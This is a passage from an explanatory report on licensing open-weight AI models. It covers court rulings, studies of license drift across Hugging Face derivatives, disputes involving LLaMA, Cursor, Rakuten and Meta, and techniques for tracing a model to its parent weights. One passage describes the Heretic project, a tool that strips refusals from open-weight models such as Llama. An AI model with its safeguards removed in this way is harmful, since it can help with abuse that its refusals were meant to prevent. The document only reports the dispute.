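Article 2 would help much less with terms that don't concern competition. For example, a political group that used V3 to spread falsehoods would not be taking DeepSeek's customers. Liao raises similar doubts about researchers who publish someone else's weights for free and companies that reuse part of a model in an unrelated field. China added a rule on data to the same law in 2025, but it also seems poorly suited to published weights. Han Kun (2026) explains that the rule prohibits taking or using other people's data through improper means, such as bypassing technical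 protections, but downloading published weights doesn't require bypassing any.

The judges seem wary of extending the *Douyin* ruling too far. In the casebook's commentary, Beijing's High People's Court warns that unfair competition law cannot solve every problem and that similarities can arise legitimately from public technology. Liao would prefer a new law giving developers a ten-year exclusive right in their parameters, with an exception for research and safety testing. Developers could enforce that right throughout China against people with whom they have no contract, whether or not those people compete with them.

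An American developer couldn't expect the same help from unfair competition law at home. The Copyright Act usually preempts such a claim when it is really about copying. Unlike a contract claim, it doesn't involve a promise that could serve as the extra element needed to avoid preemption.

### An example with two users

Suppose a developer releases a model under a license that prohibits commercial use and requires anyone who shares the model to keep the same terms. The developer sells commercial licenses for $100,000 a year. A, a student in Chicago, clicks to accept the license, fine-tunes the model on legal documents and posts the result under the MIT License. B, an American startup, downloads A's version and sells a contract-checking product built on it. B has never seen the original license.

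The developer has a good contract claim against A, who promised to keep the terms and didn't. Preemption is unlikely to defeat that claim in Chicago, because of *ProCD*, but in New York A could argue that the claim is preempted because the developer, like Genius, is only trying to control copying. The developer could ask for the $100,000 that B should have paid, but it would have to prove that A's breach caused that loss, and A probably can't pay. A court might order A to take the model down, but B would still have its copy.

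If the license hadn't required A to keep the same terms, even this claim would be doubtful, because posting a model for free isn't obviously a commercial use.

B has the money, but the developer has no contract with B, whose only agreement is the MIT License from A. The developer can't easily argue that B induced A's breach, because A had already posted the model when B found it. The developer could claim that B profited unjustly from its work, but American courts would probably hold that copyright law preempts that claim. Unless copyright protects the weights, B can keep selling its product.

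If copyright does protect the weights, B infringes by copying the model. A couldn't give B rights that belonged to the developer, so the MIT License covers at most A's own changes. B's good faith might reduce the damages but wouldn't excuse the infringement. The developer could ask a court to stop B's product, and B would struggle to recover its losses from A because the MIT License disclaims all warranties.

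In Beijing, the developer could also sue B for unfair competition. B would reply that it had followed the only license it saw. This defense is reasonable, but it would be weaker if A's page had named the original model, or if B had kept selling after the developer wrote to complain. The developer would also have to show that B's product harmed its business, which would be easier if the developer sold its own contract checker.

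B's position would also change if one of its engineers had downloaded the original model for a test and clicked to accept the license on B's behalf. B would then have a contract with the developer, and the dispute would be about whether the license also covers the copy B got from A. A clause like Mistral's on third-party copies would help the developer here.

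## Do fine-tuned models keep the original license?

In the last example, A posted a fine-tuned model under the MIT License after promising to keep the original terms. Researchers call it license drift when a model or application states a different license from the model it was built on. Most derivative models that state a license keep their parent's. When the license changes, the new one tends to drop restrictions. Software that uses a restricted model rarely includes the model's terms.

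Nearly all the evidence comes from tags that uploaders choose themselves. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can list its license and the base model it came from at the top of its README.

### From one model to the next

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the tags of all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face to build family trees, linking each model to its listed base model. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, only 18 of them made directly from IBM's model.

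Laufer and colleagues borrow the word "mutation" from biology for a trait that differs between parent and child. If t_i is the set of licenses on parent i and t_j the set on child j, the mutation between them is

m(i, j) = 1 − |t_i ∩ t_j| / |t_i ∪ t_j|

Hugging Face records one license per model. The license changed across 14.98 percent of the 320,065 links between models, or about 48,000 links.

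A harmless switch from MIT to Apache 2.0 counts as much here as the loss of a non-commercial clause, so this is not a rate of violations. The direction of the changes is more informative. The researchers checked which way models moved more often between pairs of the 20 most common licenses. They then ordered the licenses in a way that matched 132 of the 140 directions they found. Restrictive licenses come first, led by those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1. MIT and Apache 2.0 are in the middle, and several licenses that require people to share under the same terms are near the end.

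When developers replaced Gemma's terms on a fine-tuned model, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and they forbid uses such as sexual chatbots. Apache 2.0 and MIT also require people to pass on the license text, but neither forbids any particular use. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal enforcement.

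Confusion may also explain some of the wrong license tags on fine-tuned models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that Gemma 2 was a split release, with code under Apache 2.0 and weights under Google's own terms. Someone who checked only the code's license would have wrongly tagged a fine-tuned Gemma 2 as Apache 2.0. Google has since moved at least part of the family to a permissive license. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists Gemma 4 E4B under Apache 2.0 in November 2026, so that tag is correct for a fine-tuned version of that model.

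*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 908,449 models with a declared parent or child. It counted only the license changes that replaced a restrictive license with a permissive one, and also recorded how many models had no license. In the table, an adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model, and quantization compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely.

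| How people made the new model | Parents with no license | New models with no license | Links where a permissive license replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Quantization | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |

The 8.05 percent for fine-tuning understates how often restrictions disappear, because it is a share of all fine-tuning links, including many whose parent models had permissive licenses and so no restrictions to remove. If a quarter of the parents had restrictive licenses, for example, the restrictions would have disappeared in almost a third of those cases. Han and colleagues don't report how many parents had restrictive licenses. They suspect that people who have spent money and used private data on fine-tuning wrongly believe they can license the result as they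 like.

The loss of license tags is sharpest among adapters, but it probably does the least harm there. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights, so users have to get those separately, and Meta requires them to accept the Llama license before downloading from its official repository. A fully fine-tuned model comes with all its weights, so its users may never visit Meta's page.

### From model to application

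Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models to the software that uses them. They collected the metadata of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to April 2025. They selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files containing a model's full name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base". To exclude files that only mention a model, for example in a comment, they analyzed each file's structure and looked for about 11,000 known patterns of code that run a model. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They identified the projects' licenses with ScanCode, a program that recognizes license texts.

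Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project where both licenses could be classified, 128,568 (35.5 percent) had conflicting licenses, nearly always because the project's license was permissive and the model's was not. Permissive projects using models under AI-specific licenses, such as Llama's and the RAIL family, made up 84.9 percent of the conflicts, and those using non-commercial models made up another 7 percent.

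The search found projects that load a model by name. Such a project need not contain any weights, because the program can download them from Hugging Face when someone runs it. In that case, an MIT license on the project covers the programmer's own code and the weights stay under Meta's license, which is in effect another split release. The search therefore doesn't show that a third of these programmers relicensed someone's weights.

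Jewitt and colleagues still count this as a conflict because AI licenses commonly require applications to include the original terms, regardless of how the application's own code is licensed. But Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* applies its requirements to people who distribute the model, a derivative, or a product or service that "contains" either. A program that only refers to Llama by name arguably doesn't contain any of Meta's material.

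The 35.5 percent rate depends heavily on this rule. Without the 109,214 links from AI-specific to permissive licenses, it would be 5.3 percent. The researchers also tested the links with a compatibility table from the European Commission, which doesn't account for AI licenses, and found conflicts in 3.2 percent. With a table from an earlier study, they found conflicts in 1.1 percent.

They also built a rule engine, LicenseRec, that encodes almost 200 licenses and clauses. They started with an existing table of software licenses, then added Creative Commons' official rules and their own reading of AI licenses. Two licenses conflict if one requires something the other prohibits. When the engine finds a conflict, it looks for licenses that are compatible with everything the project uses and suggests the most common ones.

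The engine found at least one suitable license for 86.4 percent of the conflicts in applications, but the projects didn't necessarily adopt it. A new license on the code also wouldn't make a programmer display "Built with Llama". Where the engine found no suitable license, the programmer would have to choose another model.

In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked developers whether they agreed with such findings. The study used a stricter rule, which treated even some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts, and found conflicts in 52 percent of 68,778 supply chains. The researchers reported 60 cases to the projects concerned, choosing active projects and problems that a change of license could fix. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered the other 40, so even in this favorable selection, nearly half of those who replied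 disagreed. Six of the confirmed cases involved AI-specific licenses, including an MIT-licensed project that used a Llama 2 model.

Programmers may neglect permissive licenses too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked models tagged MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, licenses that mainly require people to keep the license text and notices. Only 4.2 percent of 4,077 such models came with the full license text. Where a model did have the text and a copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links (5.75 percent) led to an application that kept the notice.

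A July 2026 follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues), found a similar result for AI-specific licenses. It traced chains from datasets through models to applications, and found that an AI-specific license carried over from model to application 4.2 percent of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a license with use restrictions, but of the 321 applications built on it with a known license, 314 had dropped the StarCoder license.

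Permissive licenses seem to do far better in the same study, surviving from dataset to application in 95.1 percent of chains. But the study compared only types of license, and most programmers choose a permissive license for their code anyway, so an MIT license counts as surviving even if the programmer never looked at the model's license. The two measures are not quite the same, but together they suggest that many programmers ignore model licenses, whether strict or not.

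### From Llama 3.1 to a homework app

Llama 3.1 8B is one model whose license terms get lost as people fine-tune and redistribute it. Meta's license requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, credit Llama, start the new model's name with "Llama" and comply with a list of prohibited uses.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which it made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples produced with its R1 model. In its license note, reproduced by the hosting company Novita AI, DeepSeek puts the weights under the MIT License and allows any modification, then adds that the model derives from Llama 3.1 8B and "is originally licensed under llama3.1 license". DeepSeek credited Llama, but the MIT License doesn't require the next user to follow Meta's use restrictions. Meta's license also requires the name of a fine-tuned model to begin with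 "Llama", but DeepSeek put the word near the end.

The credit is missing from the next copy, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF*, which wsdsb111 uploaded in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models at home. Its 24-byte README gives only the MIT License. It doesn't mention Meta's agreement or name a base model, so Llama appears on the page only in the model's name.

Suppose a programmer puts this copy inside a homework app and sells the app. Meta's license would require the app to display "Built with Llama" and include a copy of the agreement. Because the programmer sees only an MIT tag, they do neither, and the app's customers never learn that Meta forbids certain uses. Whether Meta could enforce its terms against the programmer depends on the copyright and contract questions above.

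Other companies kept Meta's terms when they distributed DeepSeek's model. NVIDIA lists both the MIT License and the Llama 3.1 license and adds "Built with Llama". Unsloth tags its *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* with the Llama 3.1 license. If Unsloth and wsdsb111 had both named DeepSeek's model as the parent, Laufer and colleagues' method would have counted Unsloth's correction as a mutation and wsdsb111's MIT tag as faithful inheritance. The method compares each model only with its parent, so it misses a mistake made a generation earlier.

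### Merged models

People often merge models by taking a weighted average of their weights:

θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

*Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that merges made up only 4 percent of the links between models on Hugging Face. But they are the hardest to classify, because a merged model has several parents and only one license tag. If one parent is under Apache 2.0 and the other under Llama's license, a merge tagged Apache 2.0 has kept one license and lost the other. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they compared relatives, since a family tree allows each model only one parent. Han and colleagues left them out of their chart of how licenses change over generations.

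Han and colleagues give the example of NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1. Its page names three parents, but the model has 19 ancestors in all. Their licenses include Meta's for Llama 3, CC BY-NC, and CC BY-NC-SA, which also requires adaptations to keep the same license. No license tag could be right for this model, because CC BY-NC-SA doesn't let people add further restrictions and Meta's license comes with a list of forbidden uses.

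The licensing problem probably began before the merge. The two ancestors with Creative Commons licenses both have "Llama-3" in their names, so their uploaders may have had no right to choose those licenses.

Han and colleagues found a conflict rate of 86.53 percent for merges, the highest of any kind of link. However, they counted a link as a conflict if the model at either end had any licensing problem, including a missing tag. A link between a carefully labeled merge and a parent with no license would count as a conflict.

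### The limits of license tags

A wrong tag may be an honest mistake. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, CleanCoder123 complained that a model made from Llama 3 had an Apache 2.0 tag and lacked Meta's license and notice files. The reply was "Thanks, it is fixed now." A study that collected its data before the fix would have recorded this model as license drift.

Training software may also fill in the license. The page for merlinyang's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B lists Apache 2.0 as the license, in what looks like standard text from Unsloth's training tool. Another user's page, for a model based on TinyLlama, has almost the same text and the same license. The tool may have supplied the license in both cases, but the pages don't prove it. About 30 percent of the derivative models that Laufer and colleagues studied had descriptions with wording such as "automatically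 generated", so defaults like this could affect many models.

Tags are also easy to remove. In the edit *Update README.md*, ar08 changed a model's license from Apache 2.0 to MIT and deleted the base model's name, so researchers relying on tags could no longer connect the model to its parent. Only 29.6 percent of models on Hugging Face named a base model when Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked in August 2025. Some of the rest were trained from scratch, but someone who wanted to hide a model's origin would also leave this tag blank. Finding those cases requires comparing the weights.

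Some license changes may be authorized. A company can negotiate separate terms with the developer, as Moonshot and Alibaba invite large hosts to do, and the tag would not show this. DeepSeek, for example, could have had Meta's permission to use the MIT License for its Llama model. Jewitt and colleagues also treated the tag "other" as no license, so an unusual license can look like a missing one in their results. New licenses written by a single developer, such as the one for Kimi K3, are likely to be tagged "other".

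Even when a model is tagged with the correct license, we learn little about how people use it. Someone can label a fine-tuned Llama correctly and still use it for something Meta forbids. Companies that run a modified model on their own servers often have no reason to upload it, so these studies can't count them. Such companies may comply better than hobbyists because they have lawyers, or worse because nobody can check. Many of the newest restrictions, including those on K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, apply mainly to these companies. Both models came out after the 2025 studies collected their data.

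## What has happened when terms were broken?

License tags only show how often terms get lost, so evidence of how developers respond comes from a few disputes with a public record. The oldest began a week after Meta released its first Llama model.

### Meta's first Llama

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and released the code and weights on different terms. It put the code for running the model on GitHub under the GPL, where anyone could download it, but gave the weights only to approved applicants. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organizations could request the weights if they agreed to a non-commercial license.

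About a week later, someone posted the whole set on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users' computers share with each other in pieces. No single server holds a torrent, so Meta couldn't ask one company to delete it.

A developer called shawwn described what happened next in an interview with The Verge on 6 March. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, and while waiting, shawwn looked through the partly downloaded files and found that the leaker had accidentally included the personal download link from Meta. The link still worked and delivered the weights straight from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. shawwn told everyone about it, and Meta shut the link off within two hours.

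By about 3:30 in the morning, shawwn had copied everything to a storage service Cloudflare had recently launched and changed a download script to use the copy. Distributing files this large to many people normally costs thousands of dollars because hosting companies charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers, but Cloudflare's service did not have that charge. The announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and shawwn assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

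The openly licensed code caused less excitement than the weights. For several days people on Twitter complained that LLaMA's output was terrible. shawwn blamed the default settings in Meta's program, which did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself, and got text close to GPT-3's after changing a few of them. One person working for a while could fix the code but could not have replaced the weights.

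On 20 March, OpSec Online sent GitHub a takedown notice on behalf of Meta (2023) against llama-dl, shawwn's repository, which told computers where to get the weights. OpSec alleged that most of the repository's forks (other users' copies) also infringed, after checking what it called a representative number. Because there were more than a hundred forks, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

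In the notice, Meta relied on copyright and unspecified "exclusive rights" rather than on its license, because shawwn had apparently never applied for access or agreed to any terms. GitHub didn't have to decide whether copyright covers weights, since US law shields a platform from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material after such a notice. A user who disagrees can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has sued. A developer can therefore get weights removed under a copyright that no court has confirmed, as long as nobody sends a counter-notice.

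Meta had a much better claim against the leaker, who must have accepted the license to get the link. shawwn thought Meta could identify this person by comparing the link in the torrent with the ones it had sent. But even a successful lawsuit would not have undone the leak.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that LLaMA was available to anyone in the world, "without monitoring or oversight". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had sent takedown notices or cease and desist letters. They also doubted that "leak" was the right word, since they thought Meta should have known that the model would spread.

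The senators' letter listed some early uses of LLaMA. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it and soon taken it down because it gave false and troubling answers, not because of the license. The letter doesn't mention any use that the license had stopped.

Meta released Llama 2 that July under a license that allowed commercial use by all but the largest companies. The leak may have made this decision easier, because afterward the research-only limit mostly restricted people who were willing to comply with it.

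### Cursor's Composer 2

The best-known dispute of 2026 was over a label. On 19 March, Cursor, a popular AI coding tool since renamed Grok Build, launched a model called Composer 2. In its launch post, it called the model "frontier-level" for coding and didn't mention that anyone else had helped make it.

Less than a day later, a developer noticed the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a reply from Cursor's API, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. In that name, "k2p5" is K2.5, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" is probably a date, two days before the launch. Kimi K2.5 was then one of Moonshot's best models, and its license requires very large products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in their user interface.

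Moonshot engineers joined the discussion, and the company at first raised concerns about a possible license violation. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* records a Moonshot post, since deleted, which pointed out that Composer 2 had the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as Kimi. A shared tokenizer is a strong hint that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, though a developer can reuse another model's tokenizer without its weights.

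Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, soon confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base for Composer 2. He said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and that Cursor believed it was following the license through Fireworks AI, which hosted the model for it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that Cursor had compared several base models and found Kimi the strongest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss."

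The remark about computing doesn't help Cursor with the license. Moonshot's original clause for K2, which Willison reproduces, covers "any derivative works" of the model and sets no minimum share of computing. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which Cursor's research team published later that month, the team continued training K2.5's weights on a large collection of mostly code and then used reinforcement learning, which updated all the parameters. This is fine-tuning on a very large scale, and the result is plainly a derivative model.

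Moonshot changed its tone within hours. On 20 March it congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation. Willison (2026) preserved the full statement, which ends with a note that Cursor uses K2.5 through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

This ended the dispute but didn't settle whether Cursor had complied with the display clause, which the statement doesn't mention. Cursor hadn't needed Moonshot's authorization to use K2.5, because the license let any company host, retrain or sell the model. The only extra duty for a large product was to display the label. "Authorized" could mean that a private agreement had replaced that duty, or only that Moonshot had decided not to complain.

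If there was such an agreement, it isn't clear who made it. Robinson referred to commercial agreements involving Fireworks, but Fireworks could waive the label requirement for Cursor only if Moonshot had allowed it to. The companies haven't published the terms.

The revenue threshold also leaves some room for argument. Tech Newsday reports that Cursor's revenue exceeded $20 million a month, and that its interface called the model Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. The clause covers the revenue of the product or service that uses the model. If that product is the whole coding tool, Cursor was over the limit. Cursor might argue that only what customers paid for Composer 2 counts, since it was one of several models they could pick. That revenue would have been very little on launch day.

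Cursor has since been open about using Kimi. Cursor's *Composer 2.5 is now live!* lists "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the model's features. The product page, Cursor's *Composer*, also credits Moonshot, while adding that 85 percent of the computing went into Cursor's own training. These credits are on web pages, but Moonshot's clause requires the name on the product's user interface.

Moonshot and Cursor have both since made a repeat less likely. Moonshot's license for K3, released in July, exempts companies that use the model through a certified partner, so a customer in Cursor's position could rely on the license itself if its host were certified. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and would have no labeling obligation to anyone for that model.

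### Rakuten AI 3.0

In the same week, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten got into trouble over the MIT License, which imposes almost no conditions. Rakuten had announced Rakuten AI 3.0, with about 700 billion parameters, as the largest high-performance AI model developed in Japan, and had released the weights under Apache 2.0. A government program had paid for some of the computing.

Developers opened Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration file, which tells software how to load the weights, and found the model type "deepseek_v3". The number of layers (61) and their width (7,168) also matched DeepSeek's V3. This took them less than a day, according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026).

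The MIT License lets people modify a model, sell it and release their own version under different terms, so Rakuten was free to choose Apache 2.0 for its own work. But it had to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice and the MIT License text. According to King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese technology site, Rakuten had left these out and published only its own license. Critics called this "license laundering". Rakuten then added a NOTICE file that acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright.

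The site is openly hostile to Rakuten, and some of its claims go too far. It calls the model a mere rebrand of V3, but a configuration file shows only a model's design, not how much further training it has had. Rakuten (2026) states on the model's page that it built on its own bilingual data and engineering, which is quite possible. The page credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming DeepSeek, although it lists V3's exact size, 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active for each token.

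The NOTICE file was a sensible choice because Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes a work to keep the credits in such a file. People who build on Rakuten's model should therefore pass on DeepSeek's name as well. Strictly, the MIT License also requires every copy to include the license text, so acknowledging the copyright alone would meet only half of Rakuten's obligation.

The omission would be more serious if Rakuten started from the original V3 weights, which DeepSeek released under its old agreement. A notice wouldn't be enough in that case, because Apache 2.0 doesn't pass on the agreement's list of forbidden uses. The configuration file can't show whether Rakuten used those weights or V3-0324, since the two have the same structure. Rakuten most likely started from a newer version, which was better and had a less restrictive license.

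People in Japan complained mainly that Rakuten had taken public money for a national model and quietly used a Chinese one, not that a copyright notice was missing. An AI researcher known as umiyuki asked why Rakuten had become so vague, when it had openly said that its earlier RakutenAI-7B was based on a model from Mistral. Jewitt and colleagues found that missing notices are very common on Hugging Face, and few make the news. King of Computer Media reports no complaint from DeepSeek, which would have struggled to show that it had lost any money.

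### Meta and Heretic

Meta still sends legal notices. In May 2026, the Heretic Free Software Project received one. Its program alters open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests, and the project had published altered versions of several models, including Llama.

Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarizes Heretic's announcement on Reddit. A company representing Meta sent the notice electronically, much as OpSec did in 2023. The project removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled and said it was "recanting". It also criticized how Meta made Llama and mentioned the lawsuits and investigations Meta was facing.

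It isn't clear which term Heretic allegedly broke. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that the project didn't fully disclose Meta's claims, and guesses that they involved the Llama license. Meta could have objected to the removal of the model's refusals, a missing copy of the license, or a name that didn't begin with "Llama".

Meta got what it asked for without going to court, but probably not much more. Anyone can still download Heretic's program and run it on their own copy of Llama. The project mirrored its code on Codeberg, a hosting site in Germany, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider. If it succeeds, the project itself will be the only party left to send a notice to.

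### The record in court

When Henderson and Lemley reviewed the record in 2025, no developer of an open-weight model had gone to court over its terms. They found that people regularly broke the terms of both open and closed AI models. Some companies had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction. Suspending an account doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from using them.

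Meta didn't sue over the Llama leak either, although someone who had agreed to the license had clearly breached it and a link might have identified them. The developers had less reason to sue in the 2026 disputes, because Moonshot called Cursor a partner within a day and Heretic did what Meta wanted.

Douyin won its case in Beijing against a company that copied its comic-character model, but Douyin had never offered the model for download or licensed it to anyone.

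Suing could also leave a model developer worse off. If a judge ruled that copyright doesn't cover weights, every platform could ignore the developer's takedown notices, and hosts would know they could safely use a copy from someone else. Without such a ruling, a letter from a large company is often enough to make people comply. Heretic's developers would have needed a lawyer and a lot of money to find out whether Meta was right.

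Public officials have been more willing to sue over what people do with these models. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued websites that made fake nude images of real people (*People v. Sol Ecom*). Henderson and Lemley cite the complaint because it describes how people modified open-source image generators for this purpose. The city attorney relied on California's law against unfair business practices and asked for civil penalties and an injunction. No model developer had to join the case, and the result didn't depend on what any license said.

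American policymakers have nevertheless given licenses some weight. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to Llama 2's list of prohibited uses. The agency then mentioned, as one option, that a government body might review and approve licenses before developers release weights, though no developer had yet tried to enforce such terms in court.

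### Who noticed, and what worked

Outsiders exposed the omissions at Cursor and Rakuten by reading labels the companies had forgotten to remove. Cursor had left Kimi's name in its API, and Rakuten had left DeepSeek's in a configuration file. The Llama leaker also left a personal link in the torrent. Moonshot and DeepSeek had no systems that reported the use of their models, and an outsider needed less than a day to find what they had missed.

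Public complaints led both Cursor and Rakuten to add credit without a court order. The licenses still mattered a little, because critics could call the omission a broken rule rather than bad manners. But this kind of pressure works best when the company is well known and the remedy is easy, such as adding a name to a blog post. A host that owed Moonshot a share of its revenue would have far more reason to put up with a few days of criticism.

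Meta used legal notices against individuals and a volunteer project. The sites that received them removed their copies, but copies on people's own computers were unaffected. In 2023, the notices arrived more than two weeks after the torrent appeared.

These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because somebody was careless in each of them. A company that wanted to hide its base model could rename it in the API and rewrite the configuration file in a few minutes. Its users would then have only the model's behavior as evidence, or the weights if the company had published them.

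## How can a model be traced to the weights it came from?

A developer who suspects a company of breaking its license first has to show that the company's model came from the developer's weights. Outsiders got their first hint from a leftover name in an API at Cursor and a configuration file at Rakuten. If a company leaves no such traces, the developer has to examine the model itself. How much that can prove depends mainly on whether the company has published the model's weights or only sells access to the model.

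### Configuration files, code and tokenizers

A configuration file shows only a model's architecture, and many developers train their own weights for an architecture that already works. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with seven models that share its architecture, including OpenLLaMA and Amber, and found no sign of common ancestry in the weights. A matching configuration file therefore justifies further investigation but does not prove copying.

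Shared code is even weaker evidence of where the weights came from. The Korean company Upstage reused open source code from Hugging Face in the inference code for its Solar Open model. Digital Today reports that the Apache 2.0 license allowed this and that Upstage later corrected the attribution.

Moonshot pointed to a shared tokenizer in Cursor's case. This is somewhat better evidence, because a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, but it isn't proof either.

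### When only a paid interface is available

If a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its servers, outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies. *Stemma*, a 2026 paper on tracing models, describes the usual situation, in which the tester has full access to the original model but gets only text from the suspected derivative. A fine-tuned model tends to answer like its parent, so the tester can check whether the two models' answers are unusually similar.

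Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test that needs only queries:

1. Choose a large number of random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model will continue with "be".
2. Send each prompt to the suspect and the supposed parent, and calculate μ, the share of prompts on which both give the same next token.
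3. Repeat this with several control models, which do similar work but are known not to be the suspect's ancestors.
4. Check whether μ is higher than the suspect's agreement with every control model, by more than chance would explain.

The last step produces a p-value for each control model, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the suspect were no closer to the supposed parent than to the control. If a suspect agrees with Kimi K3 on 320 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten control models on 240, the p-value for that control is about 0.00003. Making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the test applies stricter limits than the usual 0.05, down to 0.005 in this example. The p-value is far below even the strictest limit, so the suspect would still not look independent.

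Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships (its recall). Precision was close to 100 percent when the tester specified one suspected parent in advance, as a developer looking for models derived from its own would.

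These figures come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and K3 is 700 times larger. They also depend on good control models. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 percent on one set of models and below 10 percent on the other. More prompts didn't always help, because they raised recall but lowered precision as the test began to pick up faint similarities between models with no common ancestor.

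Shared training data can make models' outputs similar even when neither model was derived from the other. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the outputs of several models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. RWKV-4-Pile has a different architecture and tokenizer from the Pythia models, yet after a correction for what models generally have in common, its similarity to them was 0.43, the same as the Pythia models' similarity to each other. Two Pythia models scored only 0.05 to 0.10 against Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on other data. Since most developers train on much of the same web text, a careless tester could easily accuse a company of copying a model it never used.

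Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* by using the order of the training data. Models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so the order used in one training run should not affect a model trained separately on the same texts. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text and checks whether it rises with the text's position in the original training run.

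In a trial on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. That is far stronger evidence than a similarity score, but it is harder to obtain. The tests used about 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model, and the tester needs the training data in its original order, which outsiders rarely have. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't want to reveal everything could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

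Sometimes a developer has only text that someone has posted, and no interface to query. One version of the training-order test can work from such text, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to retrain part of its model several times for comparison. Neither is a practical way to link a single fake news story to DeepSeek-V3.

A developer can also train a model before release to give a secret response to a secret prompt, which serves as a fingerprint. If a suspect model gives that response, it almost certainly came from those weights. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after further fine-tuning. This method doesn't work for models already released without a fingerprint.

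All these tests are easier to defeat when the suspected company expects them, because it controls its interface and can filter or alter the model's replies. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the company does neither, and so does *Stemma*.

### A false alarm over Solar Open

Published weights allow much stronger tests, but a bad comparison can still mislead. On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, head of the Korean startup PsionicAI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Ko had found a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing between layers. Upstage was competing in a government program that required teams to train their models from scratch.

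Upstage presented its complete training records the next day at an event streamed on YouTube. It argued that these parameters would be similar in any two models. Ko apologized on 3 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

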